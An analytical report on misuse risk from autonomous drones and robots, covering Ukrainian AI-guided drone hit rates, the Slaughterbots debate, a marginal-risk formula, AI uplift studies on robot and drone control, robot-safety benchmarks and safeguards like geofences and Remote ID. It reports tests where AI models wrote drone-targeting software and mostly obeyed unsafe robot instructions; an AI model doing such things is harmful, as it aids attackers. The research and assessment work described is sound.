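Recognition software lets a machine search for a kind of target, so the person who launches it doesn't need to know exactly where the target is. CSIS reports that the distance at which Ukrainian drones could recognise targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. One company's software distinguished infantry, tanks and air-defence systems, as well as minivans and civilian cars.

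Software that can distinguish a minivan from a tank can help a crew avoid minivans or search for them. The effect on civilians therefore depends on the target list people give the machine, and that list is much easier to change than the aircraft.

Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst interviewed by UNN, explains that recognition software compares the camera image with examples loaded beforehand and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. A surrendering soldier may still match the stored pictures of a soldier. CSIS adds that developers have to keep retraining their models as the other side changes its decoys and camouflage. Without fresh images, an attacker's software would probably get worse over time.

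Picking out one particular person is harder, because a drone would have to match a face from a moving camera, often at a distance and from above. None of the combat cases described earlier involved a drone that identified an individual this way, so fears of automated assassination are still based more on prediction than on experience.

### Working without a radio link

Operators told CSIS that missions with small, low-cost attack drones typically succeed only about 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. The pilot's video can arrive two or three seconds late, the target may be moving, and hills, buildings or jammers can cut the signal. Terminal guidance, which steers the drone automatically in the last part of its flight, helps with all of these problems.

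The best-known estimate of autonomous navigation's effect comes from the same CSIS study. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, and that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The drop in drones needed follows from the higher success rate. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs on average 1/*p* drones for one success, which is about eight drones at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

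These figures come from the study's interviews, not from a trial that compared guided and unguided drones against the same targets. They may overstate the improvement, because manufacturers want to sell their modules and crews may save guided drones for the targets they are most likely to hit. A strike counts as a success if it lands within what crews call a reasonable radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. The improvement is also smaller for skilled pilots. Their hit rate rises from 30–50% to 70–80%, which is about 1.4 to 2.7 times as high, compared with the three to four times that the study gives for drones in general.

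More recent figures don't settle the matter. The Decoder repeated the study's percentages in April 2026, but this adds no new evidence. According to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, Ryan Tseng, president of the American defence company Shield AI, claimed in June that munitions using his company's software had a strike rate of 75% or more in real conflicts. That figure agrees with the CSIS range, but Tseng's company sells the software.

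A Ukrainian test in September 2026 is more useful because every company faced the same task. The defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed group that supports defence technology, invited seven manufacturers. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

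That result fits a hit rate of about 75%, but also quite different ones. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least two hits is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At a hit rate of 75%, each team would have an 84% chance of passing, so about six in seven should pass. The chance of six or more passes would still be 23% at a hit rate of 60%, but only about 6% at 50%. A rate as low as the one for unguided drones is therefore very hard to believe, at least for this task. The ministry's account mentions no jamming, smoke or decoys, so the rate at the front could be lower.

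The ministry also says that the number of hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September. This doesn't show whether accuracy improved, because hits would also rise tenfold if crews launched ten times as many guided drones at the same hit rate.

The lower demand for skill may matter more for misuse than the hit rate. CSIS found that people could learn to operate systems with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas piloting used to take many hours of practice. Skill has limited who can fly an attack drone well, and terminal guidance removes part of that limit. Automatic guidance also helps defenders. РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that interceptor drones increasingly use it against Shaheds after an operator has locked on to one.

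A machine that works without a radio link is also harder to stop, because its operator can't call it back and there is no link to jam. One expert told UNN that an operator should stay involved because a system error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to its own side or to civilians. That risk matters to armies, which have to answer for their mistakes, but an attacker who doesn't care whom he kills has much less need to be able to recall a drone.

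### One person, many machines

An attacker with 100 machines needs 100 people if each machine has its own pilot, or five if each person can supervise twenty machines. With full autonomy, one person can launch them all. This is the simplest argument that autonomy changes the scale of violence, but it leaves out the people who store, charge, load and transport the machines. If that work takes one person for every ten machines, the totals become 110, 15 and 11. Full autonomy then cuts the number of people to a tenth rather than a hundredth, and needs only four fewer people than supervision.

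Small groups keep secrets better than large ones. If, for illustration, each participant has a 2% chance of refusing or telling the police, the chance that nobody does is about 13% for 100 people, 90% for five and 98% for one. Most of the danger therefore appears once a few supervisors can replace a large group, well before the systems can run without any.

Autonomy allows one person to send a hundred drones that arrive together, before anyone can take shelter or call for help. A single pilot flying them one after another, at twenty minutes a flight, would need more than 33 hours, and the police would start looking for him after the first attack.

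Coordinating the machines is a further step, and it has proved difficult. In March 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian swarming was still limited to small experiments. The three-drone mission described earlier is only small progress for a country with such a strong reason to succeed.

A large attack doesn't strictly need coordination, however. If a hundred machines each chose at random among a hundred targets without communicating, they would choose about 63 different targets. Coordination would avoid the duplicate choices and could help the machines find gaps in a defence.

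### Plain instructions and capable hands

Robot foundation models lower the skill needed to give a robot a new task, and they could also make it harder to judge how dangerous a robot is from what it carries. A robot that can handle unfamiliar objects could use things it finds on the way, so searching it at the entrance would reveal less about what it could do inside.

So far, this ability has contributed little to violence. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies prefer small models that are trained on small datasets and run on cheap onboard chips. Hitting a vehicle doesn't require conversation or household knowledge. The most lethal autonomy in use today is therefore narrow, and safety rules in large general models would not prevent its use.

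The Straits Times reports that factories don't yet use humanoid robots as productive workers on a large scale. A robot that can't reliably sort parts on a prepared production line would be a poor choice for an attack in an unfamiliar building. But their progress is worth watching, because the improvements that would make humanoids useful in a home would also make them useful to an intruder.

### Low price and wide availability

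Price determines who can obtain the other capabilities. CSIS reports that a terminal-guidance module from one Ukrainian company cost about $50 to $100, and that developers saved money by using openly available software. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that by September 2026 more than 200 companies in Ukraine were making AI drones, and that the state's online market for military units listed 46 AI products.

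Bondar estimated in 2025 that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5%, according to Breaking Defense (2025). McAuliffe later estimated that few drones in the war had any autonomous function, which suggests that Ukraine fell well short. Breaking Defense also expected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That is too high for a fleet of constant size, which would score 2.5 times as many hits if half its drones became four times as likely to hit.

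Export limits slow such growth but don't necessarily prevent it. CSIS mentions that China banned sales of key drone parts and electronics to Ukraine, yet Ukraine kept building drones in huge numbers. A government at war, with foreign aid and a large industry, can find other suppliers far more easily than a criminal group can. CSIS also found that an enemy could copy drone hardware within weeks, while encrypted software took much longer. This suggests that restricting software would slow the spread of these weapons more than restricting hardware, at least while the software stays secret.

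### Does autonomy make killing scalable?

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. In the film, a businessman presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry small explosive charges, and boasts that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder politicians and student activists.

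The film is based on Russell's argument that autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction. A person with a rifle, or a pilot with a drone, can attack only so many people at once, so a massacre normally needs many willing killers. If each weapon finds its own victim, one person can launch as many as he can buy, and the weapons can be small and cheap enough to buy in great numbers. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they can also spare buildings and bystanders and kill only people of a chosen kind, which might tempt more people to use them.

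Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, answered the following month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. His main objection was that every weapon meets countermeasures. Governments were already working on ways to shoot down, jam and catch small drones, and he thought even chicken wire could stop those in the film. The wire is also cheaper than the drones. He also doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones for massacres and then let terrorists get hold of them. He accepted that terrorists could build crude versions themselves, but argued that a treaty wouldn't stop that. In January 2018 Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* that they still found mass destruction by such weapons plausible.

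Evidence since 2022 supports Russell's point about manpower. Ukraine wants autonomy largely because it has fewer soldiers than Russia, and terminal guidance has cut both the training and the number of drones needed for a hit. But the war has shown that a state can kill on a huge scale even with one human pilot per drone. The manpower limit Russell identified restrains small groups much more than it restrains governments.

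Scharre's doubts about supply now look mistaken for states, since Ukraine mass-produced roughly two million drones in 2024. Those drones were larger than the ones in the film, mostly piloted, and meant to attack soldiers and vehicles. The terrorist attacks described earlier involved a few drones at a time, and none shows a group with access to thousands of autonomous ones. Scharre's expectation about terrorists has held so far, although cheap guidance modules make it less safe to rely on.

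Neither man's view of defences fits the war completely. Jamming has been one reason most piloted drones miss, as Scharre would have predicted, and attackers responded with terminal guidance. Physical barriers and guns still work against guided drones because they don't need to disrupt a radio link. But Ukraine had spent years building up its air defences when it achieved a 55% success rate against jet-powered drones. An ordinary city in peacetime has very little of this equipment, and few people would put wire over every window for an attack that might never come.

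The price in the film looks much too low for what the order was supposed to achieve. Russia planned to spend 12 billion dollars on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to Russian documents that Zelenskyy described and Zoria reported. That is 480 times the price of the order in the film. The comparison is rough, because the Russian weapons are far larger and fly much further, but it shows how much defences, distance and failures add to the cost of an attack.

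Russell's claim that weapons could select victims by type is the least supported part of his argument. Drones in Ukraine can recognise broad classes such as vehicles and infantry. Finding particular people in a crowd, thousands of times and with few errors, is much harder, and no drone is known to have done it in war. The film was realistic about the injury, since a 2018 test by a Swiss government centre suggested that a very small charge against the head would usually be fatal.

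## How can the risk be assessed?

An assessor has to work out who would misuse a system, how much it would help them, and what they would do without it, because the system's capabilities alone don't determine how large the risk is. For example, a robot dog that can cross rubble may add nothing to what attackers can already do with a cheap drone, while an unremarkable software improvement may let thousands of people do something that only engineers could do before.

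### Starting with the attacker

The assessor begins by describing who might use the system as a weapon, rather than the machine itself. This might be an army, a criminal gang, a man acting alone, or an intruder who wants to take over somebody else's fleet. The description must include the attacker's aim, because a cartel that wants to frighten a rival needs different capabilities from someone who wants to kill as many strangers as possible.

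The assessor next lists what each of these actors lacks. An army may be short of pilots, while a lone attacker may lack money, technical skill, materials, a way past a fence, or the willingness to be caught. The assessor then compares each list with what the machine or model supplies. Terminal guidance, for example, supplies piloting skill that a beginner lacks but an experienced pilot already has. If the system supplies nothing on an actor's list, it adds no risk from that actor.

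The assessor then estimates how much harm a successful attack would cause and, finally, how much harm the same people could cause without the system. This last step is easy to forget. If a man who would have driven a car into a crowd sends a robot instead and injures the same number of people, the robot has added no casualties.

The difference between the two situations is the marginal risk, which is the harm a system adds beyond what the same people could do without it:

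marginal risk = (A₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (A₀ × p₀ × h₀)

Here *A* is the number of actors who make an attempt in a given period, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average number of casualties per successful attempt. The first bracket describes the world with the system and the second the world without it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that without the system, 50 people a year would try a certain kind of attack, 2% of them would succeed, and each success would cause three casualties. That makes 50 × 0.02 × 3 = 3 casualties a year. If the system raises the success rate to 6%, the total becomes 50 × 0.06 × 3 = 9, so the system adds 6 casualties a year.

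But if the attack becomes easier, more people may try it. With 200 actors instead of 50, the total is 200 × 0.06 × 3 = 36, which is 33 more than without the system. The higher success rate alone would have added 6, and the additional actors alone would have added 9 (200 × 0.02 × 3 is 12). The other 18 come from the 150 additional actors also having the higher success rate.

A skill barrier therefore protects people both by making attempted attacks fail and by discouraging attempts. An assessor who measured only how much better existing attackers became would report added harm of 6 and miss more than four fifths of the total.

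The figure of 33 assumes that the newcomers would not otherwise have attacked. If all 150 would have attacked by other means, with a 2% chance of success and three casualties per success, they would have caused 9 casualties on average anyway, and the marginal risk would fall to 24. The marginal risk can be negative if the same technology helps guards or air defences more than it helps attackers.

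An average of three casualties per successful attack can also result from very different situations. Every successful attack might hurt three people, or one in a hundred might hurt 300 and the rest nobody. The marginal risk is the same in both cases, but hospitals and police would have to prepare quite differently.

### The inputs nobody can estimate well

Harm is usually the easiest input to estimate, because the payload, speed and number of machines put some limit on it. The success rate is harder to estimate, because police hear about many failed attacks but not about attackers who give up because their software never works. Experiments can measure parts of the success rate, such as whether a beginner can get a robot to follow a program.

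The number of potential attackers is the hardest input to estimate. People who would attack only if it were easier haven't yet done anything that researchers could count, and one widely reported attack could change how many people consider it. The comparison between mobile autonomous AI systems and other means of attack also changes over time, as those other means become cheaper or easier to get.

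These uncertainties multiply. If the number of actors could be anywhere from 20 to 500, the success rate from 2% to 10%, and the casualties from 1 to 30, the expected total is between 0.4 and 1,500 casualties a year. Those numbers are invented too, but ranges that wide would not be unusual for something that has rarely happened. A single figure for the risk from armed household robots therefore deserves suspicion.

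Estimates of relative risk are more reliable than estimates of total casualties. If a safeguard halves attackers' success rate and changes nothing else, it halves the expected casualties whether there are 20 attackers or 500. Measuring how much a system helps attackers is therefore useful even when the number of people who want that help is unknown.

### Robot dogs with and without an AI model

Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by randomly dividing people into two groups, only one of which can use an AI model, then comparing their results. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) applied this method to robots. The AI company recruited eight of its own researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, and randomly split them into two teams of four. In August 2025, each team had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller,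 then with their own program, and finally without human steering.

The team with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and reading its sensors. The other team believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

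Random assignment was less able to even out differences in skill here than in a large trial. Team members worked together, so the experiment amounts to one comparison between two teams, and one unusually good programmer could have accounted for much of the gap. The hint probably made the gap smaller. But everyone in the study used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool, and Anthropic expects a narrower gap among people less used to AI.

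The result also measures mainly time, while the formula uses the chance of success. An attacker with three months to prepare gains little from saving three hours, unless the frustration of those hours would have made him give up. Project Fetch therefore suggests that AI help might increase the number of people who get as far as a working robot. It gives much less reason to think that AI help would make a patient and skilled attacker succeed more often.

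A small accident also happened that day. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

### Models that work alone

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) removed the human teams. Before the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 had failed on its own because it couldn't work out how to connect to the robot. In the follow-up, published ten months after that experiment, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 tried a subset of the tasks three times. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, and approved the model's commands.

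Opus 4.7 needed an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had completed, and its times varied little between trials. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. But the model still couldn't fetch the ball, because it didn't control its movements well enough to avoid knocking it about. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers managed to program the robot to fetch the ball.

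Three trials with one robot are a small sample, but a nineteenfold difference in speed is hard to explain by luck. The experiments also differed in who could benefit. In the first, it was technical staff who could read and correct the model's code, while in the second, the person at the laptop needed almost no skill for the part the model could do.

The next test, Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, used a task closer to possible misuse, in which a small drone has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, divided the task into five parts: building a map, finding the drone's position on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person, and following them. It tested 15 models from three developers in simulation. To pass a part, a model had to match software that AI experts at Andon Labs had written with the help of coding agents.

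The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts in at least one of ten runs on four of the five parts, but on average it matched them on only three. It reached about 47% of their level at building the map. On a real drone, it detected and followed the person noticeably better than the experts' software, but it couldn't fly between rooms. In one attempt, it steered into a wall it mistook for a doorway.

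This failure illustrates that a chain of tasks depends on every step. If each of five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 33% of the time. One very weak step can keep the chain's success rate near zero while the others improve, and once somebody fixes that step, the chain suddenly works. Anthropic and Andon Labs give this as a reason for testing each step separately, because testing only the whole chain hides steady progress until the end. The drone flew slowly, in a single office with few people, so the results are not evidence that a model could follow someone through a crowded street.

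Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes simulated tests in which models wrote software to guide a small drone to a vehicle. Claude Opus 5 performed best, hitting the vehicle 20% of the time across nine levels of difficulty and 540 launches. It hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches, but no model consistently hit camouflaged or evading vehicles. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, hit the vehicle on 1.6% of launches.

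The models worked without internet access or human help, so Anthropic treats the results as a minimum. But simulation could make the models look better than they are, because the simulated camera images were far simpler than real ones. The study had no group of people working without AI, so it didn't measure uplift. It also tested how well the models could find people. The best model located 23.7% of 6,000 outdoor photographs to within a kilometre. That would help an investigator a great deal, but it is far too coarse to direct a machine to a house.

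Anthropic expects that a shortage of materials and manufacturing equipment will still hold many attackers back. Using the invented numbers from before, suppose an attack needs both working software, which 20% of attackers can produce, and materials, which 10% can obtain. If the two are independent, the success rate is 2%. If AI raises the software figure to 60%, the success rate rises to 6%. Even if every attacker had perfect software, the success rate would be only 10%, because the other 90% would still lack materials.

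All three projects involve a company testing its own products, and a company that sells AI benefits when its models look powerful. Drone-Bench, the drone test in Project Pilot, is somewhat less exposed to this bias because Andon Labs ran it and Anthropic had no access to the benchmark. The published failures also make the results more believable. Anthropic reports that it has caught people misusing its models to work on drones as weapons, but these cases don't show how many other actors there are or how much the models helped.

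### Can models recognise danger?

Other research tests whether the model directing a robot can recognise what could hurt someone. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version of ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's series of such tests. Two general-purpose models gave the desired answers about 90% of the time on questions based on hospital injury reports.

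*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which is harder and has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos, and 164 images with a stated limit on what the robot can do. One scenario, based on a real case, involves a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury, judge how serious it is, and say whether a proposed action would make things better or worse. Five people rated each written scenario and video, and the researchers dropped those with too much disagreement.

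Three leading models of the time identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. They did worse at judging whether an action was safe, where the top score was 74%. They also did worse with video than with text. GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower, which is a serious weakness in a model meant to direct a machine using a camera. In the image test, the models had to obey limits such as the maximum weight the robot could lift, and they broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

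Those models are now old. Google DeepMind introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its new robot models in July 2026. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether the planning model refuses to pass unsafe commands to the model that moves the robot, can predict that a task is impossible, and calls a person when unsure. Her announcement gives no scores.

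Two related tests measure how well a robot's planning model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report large gains on both for the new model, and write that it stopped a humanoid when someone came close and resumed when the area was clear. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article on a software company's blog, copies the figures from the accompanying chart. The new model scored 97.9% on safety instructions and 93.0% on detecting people within a metre, up from 47.2% and 51.1% for its April predecessor. A model that scores 97.9% still fails about one test instruction in 48. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work.

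ASIMOV is useful for preventing accidents, but much less useful for assessing misuse. A model can score 100% at recognising which actions would injure a child and still carry one out when told to. A robot needs the same knowledge to cause an injury as to avoid one. The results also don't automatically apply to a real workplace. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic evaluates the AI model under test conditions but doesn't certify the whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

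*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six AI models would obey unsafe instructions while directing a pair of real robot arms, which were fixed in place rather than mobile. Each model received each of four instructions 20 times, for 480 trials in all. Four of the models refused in most trials of an instruction to stab a baby doll. The other three instructions risked a fire or similar damage, and no model refused any of them more than once in 20 trials. With so few trials, the true refusal rates could be somewhat higher. A model that refused 20% of the time would still refuse at most once in about 7% of 20-trial sets.

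The same study found that the models were quickly getting better at ordinary tasks. On four such tasks, including stacking bowls and sorting objects, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. An assessment made with last year's model may therefore be out of date even if the robot hasn't changed.

An assessment of one model does not carry over to another. *LEASH* (2026) reports harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92% for six models directing robots on its benchmark. A regulator who approves a robot body without knowing which model will direct it therefore misses much of what determines the danger.

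### Three methods built for other purposes

Governments and companies have established methods for assessing drones, weapons and AI models, but each covers only part of a misuse assessment.

Aviation authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, for drone flights that need individual permission. JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities, developed it. An operator describes the planned flight and works out a ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. The chance of meeting a crewed aircraft determines the air risk class. The two classes together place the flight at one of six levels, and at higher levels the operator must provide more evidence about the drone, the crew and the procedures.

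SORA is good at identifying drones that are too heavy to fly safely over a particular neighbourhood and operators with no plan for a lost radio link. Its requirement to keep a drone within the planned area can also limit the damage from some takeovers. But it treats crashes as a matter of chance. In a hypothetical case where a drone falls once in 10,000 flight hours and someone is underneath one time in 500, it would hit a person once in five million hours. Neither probability applies to a deliberate attack, because the attacker doesn't need the drone to fail and can choose a place where people are standing. SORA also excludes weapons carried as payload and relies on an honest application, which an attacker would not submit.

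Unlike SORA, military testing deals with deliberate violence. Testers try a weapon in increasingly realistic conditions, ideally with jamming, decoys, bad weather and opponents who adapt. The Ukrainian trial of seven guidance systems described earlier was a simple example. These tests can reveal that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle or keeps flying after an order to return. Armies also review the legality of new weapons separately.

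Rare errors are much harder to find than common ones. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000 trials without an error, and a software update could force them to start again. Military testing also assumes that the army remains the user. A weapon can pass every test and still create a large risk if thieves steal it or another country copies it, and its reliability then makes the risk worse.

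AI developers' safety frameworks come closest to measuring marginal risk. A developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests each new model against them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model crosses one. These tests can catch a model that makes scarce expertise widely available, which neither SORA nor weapons testing would do. However, they usually cover only the model, not the robot, the payload or the place. They also cover only developers who choose to have a framework, and only the models those developers test.

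The frameworks mostly concern much larger disasters. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attacks in the worked example caused 36 casualties a year. A model could increase their total effect twelvefold without coming near that definition, even though any police force would consider such an increase a serious failure.

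It is uncertain whether any 2026 framework sets a threshold for robots or conventional weapons. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind documents above don't include one, but they are test reports and product descriptions rather than the frameworks themselves. Anthropic responded to weapons misuse by adding classifiers, programs that detect and block certain requests, and its account doesn't connect them to a threshold. Project Fetch links robotics to Anthropic's framework only indirectly. The company already had a threshold for AI that can carry out AI research by itself, and it argued that a model approaching that threshold might also improve abruptly at operating hardware.

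A threshold for conventional weapons would be harder to set than one for biological weapons. Engineers use the same tracking and navigation software for rescue drones and attack drones, so a model that scores badly on every weapons test would probably also do poorly at robotics engineering in general. A workable threshold would need to be based on uplift, for example whether beginners with the model can complete a task that beginners without it can't. The published tests of weapons software don't include that comparison.

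### Scenarios are not probabilities

When data are missing, institutions sometimes write scenarios of the future. In December 2025, the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a report on robots and unmanned systems through 2035. It describes police dealing with hijacked robots, criminals who use drones, and crowds who attack machines because automation has taken their jobs. Europol presents these as plausible futures to prepare for, not as forecasts.

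RAND, an American research institute, has run an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants play senior American officials in a sudden crisis in which AI systems may be acting outside anyone's control. They have to decide what to do before they know who or what is responsible.

Neither project can supply the missing numbers in the formula. The organisers of an exercise decide that the crisis happens, so the exercise is no evidence of how likely the crisis is. If ten groups of officials all fail to contain an imaginary robot attack, this may be evidence that officials are badly prepared, but not that robots will attack.

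Each event added to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true. A scenario that depends on six independent events, each with a 50% chance, has a probability of about 1.6%. Even professional forecasters can still judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher estimate, although the second scenario can't be more likely because it includes the break in relations and adds an invasion.

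Scenarios can still improve the earlier steps of an assessment. Assessors can use them to identify an attacker nobody had considered, such as an angry former employee who still has access to a fleet, and then check what that person would lack and what the fleet would supply. Scenarios can also reveal gaps in a response. If nobody in an exercise knows who has the authority to make a manufacturer halt its robots, officials can fix that without first agreeing on whether the probability of the crisis is 10% or 0.01%.

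## What limits can be built in beforehand?

A maker can build limits into a machine that lower an attacker's chance of success before anyone knows who the attacker will be. The value of a limit depends on whom it has to stop. A careless user breaks a rule without meaning harm. An opportunist means harm but uses the machine unmodified. A skilled group can alter the machine's hardware and software, and a state can build its own machines.

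### Geofences

A geofence is a software boundary that a machine is programmed not to cross. A drone works out its position from satellite signals and compares it with a stored map. Inside a forbidden area its motors won't start, and if it reaches the edge of one in flight, it flies no further.

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced its geofences in 2013. DJI (2025) describes them as a voluntary feature to keep pilots from straying near airports, prisons and government buildings. On 13 January 2025 the company replaced its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app displays an alert and the pilot decides whether to fly on. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier and started converting the remaining zones worldwide on 17 November 2025 (DJI, 2025).

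DJI gave its reasons in a separate article. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and they had not made geofencing compulsory in the decade since DJI introduced it. Pilots who got instant permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone, which delayed rescue services. DJI's zones also followed an international airport standard that didn't always match the FAA's map. DJI denied any political motive.

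The practical complaints are convincing, but they justify a better map and faster unlocking, which DJI could have provided without giving up enforcement. Its claim that the system was always educational is weaker, because a system that keeps a drone grounded until DJI issues a licence enforces a rule. The regulator, the FAA, did not object, however. It told Hunterbrook for *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* that it doesn't require geofencing from manufacturers.

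Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said in Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* that there was substantial evidence that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by an FAA-funded university alliance, predicted more flights into protected areas. Experts in an Associated Press story carried by The Independent urged the FAA to consider making geofences compulsory.

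The number of reported drone sightings near American airports has not clearly risen since DJI's decision. Drone Industry Review (2025), a trade site, attributes to the FAA a count of 411 for the first three months of 2025, up from 327 a year earlier. That increase could have been an effect of the decision, but *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 320 for the first quarter of 2026, slightly below the figure from before the change. Sightings then rose to 601 in the second quarter, but warm weather brings out more drones every year, and there were 617 sightings in the same months of 2025. Sightings are a crude measure, because a pilot who glimpses a drone can't tell who made it or whether a geofence would have stopped it, so these counts could easily miss a modest effect.

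Radio data are no more conclusive. A follow-on study with data up to November 2025 found that 58% of drone operations in areas covered by the FAA's controlled-airspace maps exceeded the permitted height. DroneXL (2026), a news site sympathetic to DJI, writes that the old geofences used to prevent such incursions. The earlier ASSURE study contradicts this. In its data, collected before the change, 26% of flights around the airport at Terre Haute, Indiana, exceeded the limit. At Daytona Beach, Florida, only 11% of position messages came from below the limit. In July 2024 the researchers also detected two DJI drones inside a temporary no-fly zone in Indianapolis, though they suspected the police were flying one of them.

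Geofences therefore failed to stop some prohibited flights even when DJI enforced them. They can hinder someone who wants to fly a payload to an airport or prison, and they apply equally to an intruder who has taken over a drone without altering its software. But they protect only listed places, which will rarely include a street market or a bus queue. They work best against careless users, stop some opportunists, and barely affect a skilled group that can buy or build a drone without a geofence.

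### Broadcast identification

Remote ID, which the FAA calls a digital licence plate, requires a drone to broadcast its identity, position, height and speed, along with the position of the pilot's controls or the take-off point. The drone broadcasts over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal. Only the FAA can match the serial number to a registered owner, and it can share the result with the police.

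Remote ID helps the police find a drone's pilot, which may deter an opportunist who fears arrest, but it doesn't physically block any of the five routes to harm. The deterrent works only if drones broadcast and police monitor the broadcasts, and for years too few drones and police forces in the United States did so.

In April 2025, about a year after the FAA began to enforce the rule, 50% of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to ASSURE. Overall, about 347,000 of 871,000 registrations (40%) did. Some of the others may be for drones that nobody flies any more. Manufacturers were partly to blame at first. The drone-tracking company SkySafe found only minor issues with DJI's drones, major flaws in Autel's, and no compliance at SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec (ASDNews, 2024). SkySafe profits when customers worry about untracked drones, but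 others can easily check whether a drone's signal is missing.

Police forces were no better prepared. In *Drones* (2024), GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, and in March it demonstrated an application to police at a conference. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish a plan for its own police app by August 2025, but GAO still lists the related recommendation as open.

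Even a perfect register would leave little time to act. ASSURE could detect drones only within about ten miles of a sensor, and most recorded flights lasted less than five minutes. Remote ID is therefore more useful after an attack than during one, provided the attacker used a registered drone. Honest pilots also lose some privacy, because a stranger who dislikes drones can see where they are standing.

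### Caps on speed, force and range

A maker can also program a machine never to exceed a set speed, force or travel distance. Flight data suggest that moderate caps would rarely restrict drone pilots. The follow-on study, summarised in Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, found drones hovering in 49.3% of readings, flying faster than 30 miles an hour in 7.8%, and faster than 50 in only 0.1%. Drones were within half a nautical mile (about 930 metres) of the pilot 92.6% of the time.

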